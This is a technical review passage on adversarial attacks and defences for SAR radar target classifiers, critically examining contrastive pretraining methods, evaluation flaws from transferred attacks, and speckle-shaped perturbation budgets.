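A contrastive method turns each image into a vector, its representation. It makes two altered versions of an image, for instance by cropping it or changing its contrast, and trains the network to give both versions similar vectors. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?*, build on SimCLR, one of the most common methods. If the two versions have vectors $z_1$ and $z_2$, SimCLR's loss for the first is

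$$-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_1,z_2)/T)}{\sum_{k\neq 1}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_1,z_k)/T)}$$

Here sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and the sum runs over $z_2$ and the vectors of all the other images in the batch. The constant T sets how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar images. The loss falls when the vectors of the two versions move closer together and those of the other images move away. After pretraining, the network needs labels only for fine-tuning, when it learns which vectors belong to which class.

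Pushing all other images away is awkward on MSTAR, where two chips of the same tank taken a degree apart look almost alike. In a batch of eight chips from ten equally common classes, a given chip has a 52% chance of sharing its vehicle type with at least one of the other seven. The BYOL method avoids this problem by only pulling together versions of the same image.

The alterations come from work on photographs, and some are poorly suited to radar. Flipping a chip in the range direction puts the vehicle's shadow on the side facing the radar, which can't happen in a real image.

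### An adversarial example without a label

In *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020) replaced the class label with the image itself. They used PGD, with the contrastive loss in place of the classification loss, to search for the permitted change that makes the network's representation of an image differ most from its representation of another version of the same image.

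If the vectors have length 1, the squared distance between them is 2 − 2cos φ, where φ is the angle between them. An attack that widens the angle from 10° to 80° raises this distance from 0.03 to 1.65. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the distance again.

If PGD starts from an image and measures distance from that same image, the distance is at its minimum of zero, so the gradient is also zero and PGD does not move. Starting from a random point within the budget avoids this, as does comparing the image with an altered version.

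Why should stable representations protect a classifier that doesn't exist yet? Suppose that the pretrained network stays fixed and a linear classifier on top of it separates two classes with the score s = w·z + b. If no permitted change to the chip can move its representation z by more than a distance d, then the score can change by at most

$$|\Delta s|\le\|w\|\,d$$

and any chip whose score is farther than this from zero is safe. The argument needs no labels during pretraining, but it depends on the network staying fixed. If fine-tuning also changes the pretrained weights, d may grow and the protection may disappear. PGD also gives only an estimate of d, and an optimistic one.

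### Two networks and one loss

*Adversarial Self-Supervised Learning for Robust SAR Target Recognition*, by Xu, Sun and colleagues, applies this idea to radar in a method called unsupervised adversarial contrastive learning (UACL). Like BYOL, it uses two networks and no negative pairs. The online network q, with weights θ, receives the attacked chip x′. The target network f, with weights ξ, receives a randomly altered version t(x) of the clean chip. The loss is the squared distance between their outputs after scaling both to length 1:

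$$L(x')=\left\|\frac{q_\theta(x')}{\|q_\theta(x')\|}-\frac{f_\xi(t(x))}{\|f_\xi(t(x))\|}\right\|^2$$

At each training step, PGD changes the chip to raise this loss, and the optimiser then changes θ to lower it. The target network learns nothing directly. Its weights follow those of the online network slowly:

$$\xi\leftarrow 0.99\,\xi+0.01\,\theta$$

Without negative pairs, both networks could reach zero loss by giving every image the same vector. In practice, the slowly updated target network and the predictor, an extra set of layers in the online network, seem to prevent this.

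UACL attacks the original chip instead of an altered copy. Xu and colleagues say that altering the image before the attack may weaken the protection. The reason Fan and colleagues give is that the usual alterations often keep only a small part of the image, while a real attack works on all of it. They also found evidence for this on CIFAR-10, where their method, AdvCL, kept 50.19% accuracy under PGD with adversarial examples built from original images. A version that attacked two altered copies and used clean altered copies alongside them kept 43.51%.

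After pretraining, UACL keeps only the main part of the online network, a ResNet18 without its final layer. Xu and colleagues add a new final layer and train the whole network on clean labelled chips. Training takes 100 passes through the training set in batches of 16, or about 17,000 updates, so the pretrained weights could change a lot.

### The MSTAR results

Xu and colleagues compared UACL with four groups of methods. SimCLR and BYOL pretrain without adversarial examples. RoCL, by Kim and colleagues, and ACL, by Jiang and colleagues, use adversarial contrastive pretraining with negative pairs. The third group uses labels throughout and consists of PGD training, TRADES and a fast method that trains on one-step attacks. TRADES also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. The fourth group combines UACL with TRADES and with the fast method.

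The table gives the accuracy of ResNet18 in percent. The last column is for the Carlini and Wagner attack.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.65 | 2.02 | 1.86 | 14.85 |
| SimCLR | 99.38 | 22.93 | 2.27 | 93.57 |
| BYOL | 99.51 | 29.15 | 4.99 | 97.20 |
| PGD training | 86.23 | 79.13 | 69.98 | 84.91 |
| TRADES | 90.85 | 80.87 | 66.02 | 89.24 |
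| One-step training | 86.02 | 84.41 | 82.06 | 83.67 |
| RoCL | 92.43 | 80.73 | 65.40 | 90.38 |
| ACL | 95.34 | 74.43 | 51.88 | 80.62 |
| UACL | 95.09 | 80.92 | 60.74 | 93.20 |
| UACL, then TRADES | 90.02 | 87.88 | 84.91 | 89.65 |
| UACL, then one-step training | 96.99 | 95.38 | 92.16 | 96.82 |

PGD training lowered clean accuracy from 97.65% to 86.23%, while UACL lowered it by only 2.56 points and raised accuracy under PGD by 78.90 points. On these figures, UACL is as robust as supervised adversarial training and loses less than a quarter as much clean accuracy. Adding one-step training recovers most of the remaining loss, and the attack then has almost no effect on the network.

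### Every attack came from the undefended network

Xu and colleagues say in their settings that they computed all the adversarial examples on the standard classifier, so as to measure every defence in the same way. The first row of the table therefore shows a white-box attack, and the other rows show attacks transferred from that row's network. The 78.90-point difference is between a network attacked through its own gradients and one attacked through another network's gradients, much as in the earlier invented example, where an equally fragile model appeared to improve from 20 to 95%.

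The results for SimCLR and BYOL show how much of the gain comes from the test alone. Neither method trains against attacks, yet BYOL's accuracy under PGD is 27 points higher than the ordinary network's. Under the Carlini and Wagner attack, its accuracy is 97.20%, higher than with any of the defences. That attack searches for the smallest change that crosses the source network's decision boundary, and another network's boundary is usually in a different place. The last column is therefore close to a list of clean accuracies and gives almost no information about robustness.

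The gradient-free attacks have the same problem. Square Attack queried only the ordinary network, which still classified 70.47% of the attacked chips correctly. Most of the chips that Xu and colleagues then tested on the defended networks had therefore not fooled even the ordinary network. UACL's 85.15% accuracy on these chips doesn't rule out masked gradients.

On FUSAR-Ship, the attacks barely affected the defended networks. The PGD-trained network scored 60.47% on clean images and under every attack, including PGD with the budget doubled. The test set had only 86 ships, so each ship accounts for 1.2 points, but a working white-box attack should still have changed some of the answers. The network with one-step training scored slightly higher under PGD than on clean images.

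### Which conclusions survive

The clean accuracies don't depend on the attacks, and UACL preserved more clean accuracy than the three supervised defences in this experiment. The size of its advantage is less certain, because the PGD-trained network lost an unusually large 11.4 points and may have been poorly tuned. All three *ARMOR* networks kept over 92% clean accuracy after PGD training with the same nominal budget, and the PGD-trained network of Peng and colleagues lost 1.6 points with half that budget. UACL's advantage over TRADES is 4.2 points.

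Pretraining on MSTAR also took less time with UACL (17.5 hours) than with RoCL (25.0 hours) or ACL (29.2 hours) on the same graphics card. Xu and colleagues attribute this to UACL's lack of negative pairs.

There is also evidence that adversarial pretraining changes the network. BYOL is the fairest comparison, because it has a similar structure and was tested on the same transferred examples. UACL kept 80.92% accuracy and BYOL 29.15%. With a budget of 16/255, they kept 60.74% and 4.99%. An attacker with only an ordinary ResNet18 trained on MSTAR, and no way to query the defended system, would probably do much worse against UACL. Such an attacker is plausible in a military setting. A better-prepared attacker might attack several substitute networks at once, or train a substitute with UACL, whose code is public.

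The evidence does not support the claim that UACL matches supervised adversarial training, because that claim is based on transferred scores of 80.92% and 79.13%. It also does not support the claims that a network robust to PGD is probably robust to other attacks, or that contrastive methods resist boundary-based attacks better.

The 95.38% for UACL followed by one-step training calls for the most caution, because one-step training can fail abruptly, as it did in the CIFAR-100 comparison. Clean accuracy often recovers after such a failure, because the network no longer trades it for robustness. Here clean accuracy was 96.99% with UACL pretraining and 86.02% without it, whereas the same pretraining did not improve the clean accuracy of TRADES. Good starting weights might explain the increase, but so might this kind of failure, which adversarial examples computed on another network could easily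 miss. A white-box PGD test would show within minutes whether the training had failed.

### What stronger tests found on photographs

Fan and colleagues ran such tests on several related methods, using ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. They fine-tuned each pretrained network in two ways, either freezing it and training only a new final layer on clean images or training all the weights on adversarial examples. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

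| Pretraining | Final layer only: PGD | Final layer only: AutoAttack | Whole network, adversarial: PGD | Whole network, adversarial: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, with labels | 44.40 | 42.22 | 49.89 | 46.19 |
| RoCL | 39.54 | 28.38 | 51.35 | 47.88 |
| ACL | 42.87 | 39.13 | 52.82 | 49.27 |
| AdvCL | 50.45 | 42.57 | 52.77 | 49.77 |

Label-free adversarial pretraining helps modestly here under a strong test. With adversarial fine-tuning, the three methods score 1.7 to 3.6 points higher under AutoAttack than supervised pretraining does. Much of the robustness comes from the fine-tuning. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion in *Adversarial Robustness* with other label-free tasks, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated. In their experiments, adversarial fine-tuning supplied most of the robustness, and robust pretraining mainly shortened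 the fine-tuning from 99 passes through the data to about 50.

PGD may overestimate the robustness of these methods. RoCL's accuracy is 11 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, compared with a 2-point difference for supervised pretraining. So even a white-box PGD result for UACL might be too high.

UACL instead fine-tunes the whole network on clean images, an option Fan and colleagues left out because they think it cannot preserve robustness. But Chen and colleagues, whom they cite, report that robust pretraining still makes a network somewhat more robust after ordinary fine-tuning. UACL's resistance to transferred examples is consistent with that finding, but how much of it would remain under a white-box attack is unknown.

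### Ten percent of the labels

Label-free pretraining should help most when labels are scarce. Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 10% of the labels, about 275 MSTAR chips, or 27 per class. If those 27 were evenly spaced in azimuth, the labeled views of each vehicle would be about 13° apart.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.15 | 2.02 | 2.02 |
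| PGD training | 42.76 | 42.64 | 42.72 |
| TRADES | 40.87 | 37.77 | 37.90 |
| One-step training | 41.24 | 40.99 | 41.03 |
| RoCL | 63.42 | 62.02 | 61.77 |
| ACL | 68.20 | 47.90 | 45.18 |
| UACL | 64.45 | 62.35 | 61.28 |

Clean accuracy falls to around 42% with supervised adversarial training but stays at 63 to 68% with the contrastive methods. One likely reason is that 27 chips per class leave large gaps between the neighbourhoods that a robust classifier has to fit. The contrastive methods could presumably learn from the other 90% of the chips without their labels.

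The other two columns have the same defect as before. The three supervised defences even do slightly better when the budget doubles, which could not happen under a worst-case attack.

UACL also loses clean accuracy when labels are few, which the full-label results don't show. Its clean accuracy is 12.7 points below an ordinary network's when that network is trained on the same few labels without pretraining. Xu and colleagues give no results for SimCLR or BYOL with 10% of the labels, so it isn't clear whether the adversarial examples or something else in the training caused the loss.

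More recent work suggests that a shortage of labels need not reduce accuracy so much. In *General Feature Extraction In SAR Target Classification*, Muzeau, Frontera-Pons and colleagues (2025) pretrained a vision transformer by contrastive learning on a different SAR dataset. They then classified each MSTAR chip by its nearest labelled neighbours among the representations, and reached 95.9% with ten labelled chips per class, about a third as many as Xu and colleagues used. The networks and procedures differ too much for a direct comparison, but UACL's 64% seems to be limited more by its training than by the data. Muzeau and colleagues evaluated classification and the visual separation of the classes, not resistance to attacks, so their results don't show whether an adversarially trained version would keep this accuracy.

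Pretraining on radar images doesn't guarantee that a network will rely on the vehicle either. Xu and colleagues used saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influence a network's output, and concluded that UACL's network relies mainly on the target. Shaya tested another pretrained network, SARATR-X, more directly by removing parts of the chips. SARATR-X was pretrained by filling in masked regions of about 180,000 SAR images rather than by contrastive learning. When the scene changed between training and test, it classified 16.8% of whole chips correctly but 26.1% of chips that showed only the target, so the background was lowering its accuracy. The same test on UACL would be stronger evidence than the saliency maps.

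### FACTUAL: labels and two attacks

In *FACTUAL*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2024) criticize UACL for ignoring class labels during pretraining even when they are available, and for using pixel attacks that an opponent could not carry out on the ground. Their method uses labels from the start and trains on two attacks. PGD alters the whole chip by up to 8/255 in seven steps, and the On-Target Scatterer Attack adds three simulated reflectors to the vehicle in ten steps.

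Each clean chip joins its two attacked versions in one training set. Wang and colleagues began with 27,000 crops of the MSTAR training chips, so the final set has 81,000 images. For image i with representation $f_i$, the pretraining loss is

$$L_i=\log\Big(\sum_{a\neq i}e^{f_i\cdot f_a/T}\Big)-\frac{1}{n_i T}\sum_{p\in P(i)}f_i\cdot f_p$$

P(i) contains all the other images of the same class, clean or attacked, and $n_i$ is their number. In SimCLR, an image's only partner is another altered version of the same image. Here a clean T72 chip has every other T72 chip as a partner, including those with scatterers on them, and the loss pushes it away only from chips of other classes. Near-identical chips are therefore no longer treated as opposites, but the network has a harder task because it must give similar vectors to a tank seen from the front and from the side. After pretraining, Wang and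 colleagues add a linear classifier and train the full network, a ResNet50, on clean and attacked images with the usual cross-entropy loss.

| Network | Clean | PGD and scatterers together | PGD alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet50 | 99.6% | 44.5% | not reported |
| FACTUAL | 99.7% | 94.4% | 89.6% |

There is no separate figure for scatterers. If the two attacks contributed equally to the combined score, FACTUAL must have classified 2 × 94.4 − 89.6 = 99.2% of the scatterer images correctly. That would make it almost immune to three scatterers, with no loss of clean accuracy. The scatterer-trained network of Peng and colleagues kept 46.3% accuracy against a much more thorough search.

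### Which network did the attacks target?

Wang and colleagues do not name the network on which they computed their test attacks, but several details suggest that it was not the defended one. For their comparison with earlier defences, they say they follow the settings of Xu and colleagues exactly, and under those settings every adversarial example is computed on the standard classifier.

The ordinary ResNet50's 44.5% accuracy under the mixed attacks also suggests that the attacks were weak. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, white-box PGD reduced an ordinary ResNet50's accuracy to 1.73%. *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* reports that three on-target scatterers reduced the accuracy of three other undefended networks to between 8.0 and 17.1%. A mixture of two such attacks should therefore leave roughly 5 to 10%. If PGD did reduce the ordinary network's accuracy to about 2%, the scatterers must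 have left it at about 87%. So either the attacks were generated on a different network, or ten steps were too few for the scatterer search to find effective attacks. In both cases, 99.2% accuracy under scatterers is weak evidence of robustness.

The averages over all test images also look inconsistent. FACTUAL's average of 96.1% fits a test set that is one-third clean, but the ordinary network's 73.4% would require slightly more than half the images to be clean. The two rows may come from different tests, or one of the numbers may be a misprint.

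Wang and colleagues describe generating the attacked images first and then pretraining on that fixed set. But the network has no class outputs during pretraining, so an attack on the classification loss would have to come from another classifier. If so, FACTUAL is trained on attacks against a different model and is never trained on the worst-case attacks against its own weights. Testing it on new chips with attacks from the same source would then be about the easiest test possible.

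### Baselines and missing ablations

Wang and colleagues took their comparison figures from Xu and colleagues, and two appear to be wrong. They list ordinary adversarial training at 60.47% on both clean and attacked images, but that is its result on ships. On MSTAR it scored 86.23% on clean images and 79.13% on attacked ones. They also list ACL at 34.43% under PGD. That figure appears once in the earlier paper, but two other tables there give 74.43%.

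The corrections matter because Wang and colleagues present the small difference between clean and robust accuracy as an advantage of their method. FACTUAL's difference is 10.1 points, compared with 7.1 for PGD training and 10.0 for TRADES. The highest score under PGD in the earlier paper was also 95.38%, from UACL with one-step training, rather than UACL's 80.92%, and it exceeds FACTUAL's 89.6%. All these earlier scores come from transferred attacks, so none of the rankings is very meaningful.

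Wang and colleagues claim that the labels and the second attack both help, but they report no ablations, which would test this by removing one part of the method at a time. Their comparison with UACL changes the network size, number of training crops, use of labels, choice of attacks and fine-tuning all at once, so any of these could have produced the difference.

### Can one network resist both attacks?

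Peng and colleagues found that training on either PGD or scatterer attacks gave no useful protection against the other, and that training on scatterer attacks made PGD much more damaging. If FACTUAL's scores were similar in a white-box test, they would show that this conflict comes mostly from training on one attack at a time.

The linear classifier from earlier gives some reason to expect a compromise. Let it use n pixels with weights of equal size a, and let each pixel contribute an average of μ in favour of the correct class. The score then lies naμ from the decision boundary. A pixel attack can shift it by εna, which is a fraction ε/μ of that margin. A scatterer that brightens 50 pixels by 0.4 can shift it by 20a if all 50 weights have the same sign, or 20/(nμ) of the margin. Resisting the pixel attack takes strong cues, and resisting the scatterer takes many cues or strong ones. But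 a vehicle has only so many strong cues, so μ falls as n grows. With invented values and ε = 8/255:

| Pixels used, n | Average cue, μ | Margin lost to the pixel attack | Margin lost to one scatterer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.20 | 16% | 125% |
| 400 | 0.10 | 31% | 50% |
| 5,000 | 0.02 | 157% | 20% |

A loss above 100% means a misclassification. Training on pixel attacks alone would favour the classifier in the first row, and training on scatterers alone would favour the one in the last row, but each of these fails under the other attack. Training on both could produce the classifier in the middle row, which withstands either attack and the two combined. It would still fail against three scatterers, which take 150% of its margin. Mixing the attacks can stop a network from gaining one kind of robustness at the expense of the other, but it can't create strong cues that the vehicle doesn't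 provide.

The question is still open for real networks. Answering it would require training three copies of one network, one on PGD attacks, one on scatterer attacks and one on both, then testing each copy against new white-box attacks of both kinds computed on that copy. No such experiment seems to have appeared by October 2026. The most detailed recent study of adversarial training on MSTAR, by Wickramasinghe and colleagues, defines robustness as accuracy under PGD and does not test scatterers.

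## Speckle, sensor noise and attacks shaped like speckle

Every budget so far limits the change from one recorded chip. A second recording of the same field from a few degrees away would differ from the first by far more than 8/255 in most pixels, because the speckle would be different. A classifier has to handle that variation even without an attacker.

### How much speckle changes a pixel

When a resolution cell returns many weak echoes and none dominates, radar engineers call the speckle fully developed, and its statistics no longer depend on the details of the surface. The intensity I, which is the squared magnitude of the summed echoes, then follows a gamma distribution, given by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition*, as

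$$p(I)=\frac{L^L I^{L-1}}{\mu^L\,\Gamma(L)}\,e^{-LI/\mu}$$

Here μ is the mean intensity, Γ is the gamma function and L is the number of looks, which are independent images of the same area that the processor has averaged. An MSTAR chip is a single look, so L = 1 and the formula reduces to the exponential distribution $e^{-I/\mu}/\mu$, whose standard deviation equals its mean.

Classifiers usually receive the amplitude, the square root of the intensity. With one look it follows a Rayleigh distribution, whose standard deviation is a fixed fraction of its mean:

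$$\sqrt{\frac{4}{\pi}-1}\approx 0.52$$

A pixel with a mean amplitude of 0.2 therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.105, or 27/255, over three times the usual budget of 8/255. About 78% of such pixels differ from the mean by more than the budget. Averaging about ten looks would reduce the standard deviation to 8/255, but a radar that gets its looks by dividing one recording loses resolution.

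The same calculation for other brightness levels shows how unevenly a fixed budget applies. The mean amplitudes in this table are illustrative.

| Area | Mean amplitude | Natural standard deviation | Compared with 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar shadow | 0.02 | 2.7/255 | one third |
| Smooth ground | 0.06 | 8/255 | equal |
| Grass | 0.20 | 27/255 | 3.3 times |
| Bright, rough surface | 0.50 | 67/255 | 8.3 times |

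In a deep shadow, the radar records mostly the receiver's own noise. Unlike speckle, this noise has the same strength all over the image. Its phase is random, so the shadow's amplitude follows a Rayleigh distribution too, but at a much lower level.

The brightest points on a vehicle vary less than the table suggests, because one strong reflector dominates each of them and the speckle is not fully developed. If a reflector of amplitude 0.8 stands among clutter with a mean amplitude of 0.06, the pixel varies by about 12/255, whereas the Rayleigh formula would give 107/255.

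### Dark pixels and "imperceptible" changes

PGD with a budget of 8/255 can thus change a shadow pixel by three times its natural variation, but a grass pixel by less than a third of its own natural variation. Adversarial training with the same budget exposes the network to shadows that no radar would record, and to changes in grass that are smaller than the ordinary differences between two passes.

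An 8/255 change is hard to see on grass because the grain is much coarser, but it may be visible in a shadow if the display brightens dark areas. Papers on attacks often call such changes imperceptible. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue in *SRAW-Attack* that effective attacks on SAR images often have to be more visible than attacks on photographs, because a SAR image contains so little information. Their PGD examples have a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 31.5 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about 7/255. The structural similarity between these examples and the originals is only 0.51, where 1 means identical.

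Both scores come from work on photographs, and speckle makes them hard to interpret. Two independent looks at grass with a mean amplitude of 0.2 have a root-mean-square difference of 0.148, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 16.6 decibels. By that measure, two genuine images of the same field differ much more than an original and its attacked copy.

A better test of concealment would be whether the altered chip could pass as another speckle pattern. Speckle grows with brightness, and its grain depends on the radar's resolution, so neighbouring MSTAR pixels tend to vary together. A PGD perturbation has neither property, so a detector that examined texture might find it even where every change is smaller than the speckle.

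The size of speckle is a poor guide to its effect on a classifier, for the reason given in the earlier linear example. If all 16,384 pixels had a mean amplitude of 0.2 and varied independently, speckle would typically shift the linear classifier's score by 0.13, compared with 5.1 for the attack.

### The speckle-variant attack

An attack computed on one chip may rely on that chip's particular speckle pattern and fail on another network. In 2022 Peng and colleagues, the group that developed the scatterer attack, published a speckle-variant attack intended to avoid this. It manipulates the speckle pattern during the search so that the perturbation depends less on the speckle in one recording. This resembles averaging gradients over the random choices of a defence, with speckle as the random element.

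They tested a version of this attack in their scatterer paper. At each step, the attack blurs the gradient with a Gaussian window of 15 × 15 pixels, keeps only the part inside a mask, and limits the total energy of the change instead of the change at each pixel. Blurring the gradient has roughly the same effect as averaging it over slightly shifted copies of the chip. The resulting change consists of broad bright and dark patches much smoother than real speckle, so the attack's name describes its search method better than the pattern it adds to the image.

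In a comparison scaled to three scatterers, examples from the speckle-variant attack fooled networks other than the one attacked on an average of 38.3% of chips. PGD examples fooled them on 1.3%, but PGD's perturbations had less than a fiftieth of the energy of the speckle variant's.

### What a filter removes

Peng and colleagues also filtered the attacked chips or added noise to them before classification. A Gaussian filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, and a median filter replaces it with the neighbourhood's middle value. The filters covered 3 × 3 pixels on A-ConvNet's small inputs and 7 × 7 on the enlarged chips given to the other networks. The added noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, about a tenth of the speckle on grass. The table gives the average percentage of chips that fooled the eight undefended networks. Every attack's budget except DeepFool's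 was scaled to match one scatterer.

| Attack | Undisturbed | Added noise | Gaussian filter | Median filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 42.4 | 30.2 | 5.7 | 3.1 |
| DeepFool | 96.1 | 30.5 | 9.0 | 4.4 |
| PGD on a few pixels | 65.6 | 64.9 | 19.4 | 0.2 |
| One scatterer | 53.7 | 53.7 | 43.0 | 40.1 |
| Speckle-variant | 80.0 | 79.5 | 77.0 | 69.2 |

The shape of each perturbation explains much of this. A 3 × 3 Gaussian filter reduces a checkerboard of bright and dark pixels to less than 1% of its strength but leaves a patch ten pixels wide almost unchanged. A median filter removes isolated bright pixels but keeps most of a scatterer's wider spot. DeepFool's examples lie just beyond the decision boundary, so even faint noise pushes many of them back across it.

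The comparison is also uneven because the attacks differed in strength. PGD could change each pixel by only about 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual 8/255, while the speckle-variant attack had about 100 times as much energy. If that attack's mask covered 1,000 of the 7,744 pixels that A-ConvNet receives, the typical change inside the mask would be about 23/255. When the researchers raised PGD's budget to about 1.4/255, it fooled 53.8% of chips before median filtering and 7.6% after. The share of successful attacks that survived filtering doubled, from 7% to 14%. At 8/255, a filter could be much less effective than the table suggests.

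*An Empirical Study of Fully Black-Box and Universal Adversarial Attack* supports this. It tests universal perturbations, which are fixed patterns that an attacker adds to every chip, on the same eight architectures. At the second of four budgets, apparently 16/255, one pattern fooled the networks on an average of 62.4% of chips. Gaussian filtering lowered this only to 56.3%, and median filtering raised it to 63.9%. For A-ConvNet, the median filter raised it from 38.3% to 55.0%. Damage to the image from the filter is unlikely to explain the whole increase, because in the tests of Peng and colleagues the median filter left only 3.1% errors under PGD. A pattern that works on many chips and networks may have little of the fine detail that a filter removes. Random multiplicative noise, the disturbance most like speckle, weakened the pattern more than either filter did, lowering the average to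 47.4%.

JPEG compression also discards fine detail. Zhang and colleagues found that it lowered PGD's success rate against a ResNet from 79.1% to 46.2%. Their own attack warps the chip by moving nine control points, with tighter limits on the vehicle than on the background. JPEG lowered that attack's success rate only from 81.7% to 78.6%, but they concede that the warp would be difficult to produce physically.

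They also tested a PGD-trained ResNet. PGD fooled it on 48.3% of chips and the warp fooled it on 63.0%, so training against pixel changes gave some protection against warping. Both rates may be too low, because one-step FGSM did better than PGD on three of the eight undefended networks in their white-box test. This suggests that PGD had not finished its search.

### An attack that expects the filter

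These results don't show that filtering is an effective defence, because the attacks were not designed to get past a filter. An attacker who knows about a Gaussian filter can compute the gradient through it exactly, because the filter only adds and multiplies.

For the linear classifier, putting a symmetric filter in front has the same effect as blurring the weights. Suppose that the weights change sign independently from pixel to pixel. With the 3 × 3 Gaussian filter in place, an attack computed without it shifts the score by about 1.0, down from 5.1, and an attack computed through it shifts the score by about 1.5. The filter therefore helps, but testing with only the first attack exaggerates its benefit. If neighbouring weights have the same sign over wide areas, the filter protects against neither attack.

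Retraining on filtered chips could also undo the benefit, because the network may learn to give more weight to whatever fine detail remains and become more sensitive to it again.

### Training for noise and training for the worst case

Radar engineers worked on classifiers that tolerate noise long before they worked on deliberate attacks. Lang and colleagues describe a network trained with an extra penalty to discourage its features from changing with speckle. Earlier systems often used a separate program to remove noise before classification. In *Robust SAR Automatic Target Recognition Via Adversarial Learning*, Guo, Du and colleagues (2021) argue that designing the denoiser without regard to the classifier limits how well the whole system can recognise targets. Despite its title, the paper addresses noise rather than deliberate attacks. Inkawhich and colleagues, by contrast, used adversarial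 training on worst-case examples, which improved accuracy under phase errors, a type of accidental disturbance.

Noise training lowers the average loss over random disturbances, while adversarial training lowers the loss under the worst one. For a linear classifier with score s and loss ℓ, small speckle fluctuations and a small attack raise the loss by approximately

$$\tfrac12\,\ell''(s)\sum_i 0.27\,m_i^2 w_i^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad |\ell'(s)|\;\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

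where $m_i$ is the mean amplitude of pixel i. The first expression contains $m_i^2$, so training on speckle discourages large weights on bright pixels but hardly affects those on dark ones. At equal weight, a shadow pixel with a mean of 0.02 counts a hundredth as much as a grass pixel with a mean of 0.2. The attacker can change both by the same ε. A network trained only on speckle may therefore continue to rely heavily on faint differences within the shadow.

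Tolerance of speckle doesn't guarantee tolerance of other random noise. ShuffleNetV2 classifies 96.9% of ordinary, speckled chips correctly, but the universal-perturbation study found that uniform random noise at the second budget fooled it on 72.9% of chips, nearly as many as the computed pattern did (76.6%). If the noise ranged over ±16/255, its standard deviation was about 9/255, a third of the natural variation on grass. One possible reason for the errors is that added noise brightens the shadows, which speckle doesn't do. A-ConvNet misclassified no chips under the same noise but 38.3% under the computed pattern.

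*SARATR-X-v2* (2026) makes the pretraining task itself less sensitive to speckle by training the network to predict structural features of the image instead of its pixels. Across five randomly disturbed versions of each of 64 images, these features changed much less than the pixel values. The disturbances varied the intensity by roughly 5 to 25%, about as much as speckle does after averaging 400 to 16 looks. In a single-look image such as an MSTAR chip, speckle varies the intensity by 100%.

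### Budgets that follow the speckle

A budget could instead grow with each pixel's brightness, as speckle does. The attacker would then have to satisfy

$$|\delta_i|\le\kappa\,x_i$$

where $\delta_i$ is the change to pixel i and κ is the same for all pixels. With κ = 0.16, a pixel at 0.2 could change by about 8/255 and one at 0.02 by only 0.8/255.

Converting the chips to decibels has a similar effect. Single-look speckle then has a standard deviation of about 5.6 decibels at every brightness, three times the 1.9 decibels that a budget of 8/255 allows on a 60-decibel scale. A designer who trains on decibel images is using a speckle-like budget, perhaps unintentionally. This budget suits an attacker who edits stored images and wants the changes to pass as speckle, but it would be a poor model of an added reflector because it can brighten a dark pixel only slightly.

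Outside radar, *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (2021) trains networks against worst-case changes with a different limit for each input feature. As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a radar classifier trained against worst-case changes whose limits are shaped like speckle.

The closest radar example is the "noise-aware adversarial training" of Hou and colleagues. They study federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without exchanging their images. A dishonest participant can plant a backdoor by adding a small trigger pattern to some of its training images and giving them a false label. The finished model then assigns that label to any image with the trigger. Their defence trains on altered images of the form

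$$x_{\mathrm{adv}}=x\odot(1+N)+\xi\,T\odot M$$

where ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, N is gamma-distributed noise with L = 3, T is the trigger pattern, M marks the suspicious regions and ξ = 0.05 sets the trigger's strength. The noise is a random draw, and no search looks for the speckle pattern that would most increase the loss. In the sense used here, this is noise training combined with exposure to a known kind of trigger. As written, the factor 1 + N also never falls below 1, so it can brighten pixels but not darken them as real speckle would.

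The whole system works well against backdoors on MSTAR. With three of ten participants dishonest, the trigger succeeded in 10.2% of cases, compared with 98.6% under ordinary federated averaging. The system also analyses the participants' updates and gives less weight to suspicious ones, so this result can't be attributed to the noise alone. In a separate test, raising ξ from 0.02 or less to 0.05 lowered the success rate from about 15% to about 3%. This changed only the trigger term, so the speckle term does not explain the improvement. None of these tests measures resistance to PGD.

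### Despeckling as a defence

A despeckling filter estimates the image without its grain, so it might also remove a faint adversarial perturbation. No published study appears to have tested a standard speckle filter in front of an MSTAR classifier with the attack computed through both the filter and the classifier. Hou and colleagues point out that strong filtering also removes edges and fine structure that the classifier needs, so such a filter could harm classification even without an attack.

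Modern despecklers are often neural networks, which need clean images for training. A radar can't record clean images, so designers add simulated speckle to photographs. *Virtual SAR* (2020), for example, uses 31,500 aerial photographs and noise that depends on each pixel's brightness. A despeckler trained this way has had little training on the isolated bright points of a vehicle, so it might remove some of them before the image reaches the classifier.

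An attacker can also exploit the despeckler. *Exploring the Robustness of Deep Image Despeckling Models in an Adversarial Perspective* tests despeckling networks against a version of PGD adapted to denoisers, designed to degrade the restored image rather than change the predicted class.

Adversarial training can also be applied to the despeckler itself. *A Tunable Despeckling Neural Network Stabilized via Diffusion Equation* (2024) retrains a 17-layer despeckling network on PGD examples and compares it with a network based on a diffusion equation, which smooths an image much as heat spreads through a material. The second network is trained only on images with gamma noise, yet its restoration quality stays about the same across different attacks. The paper reports that adversarial training doubled the training set and nearly doubled the computation. Generating new PGD examples for every update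 would normally take far more computation than that, so the examples may have been generated once and reused. If so, the comparison was with a weak form of adversarial training. The comparison also measures the quality of restored test photographs, not the recognition of radar targets.

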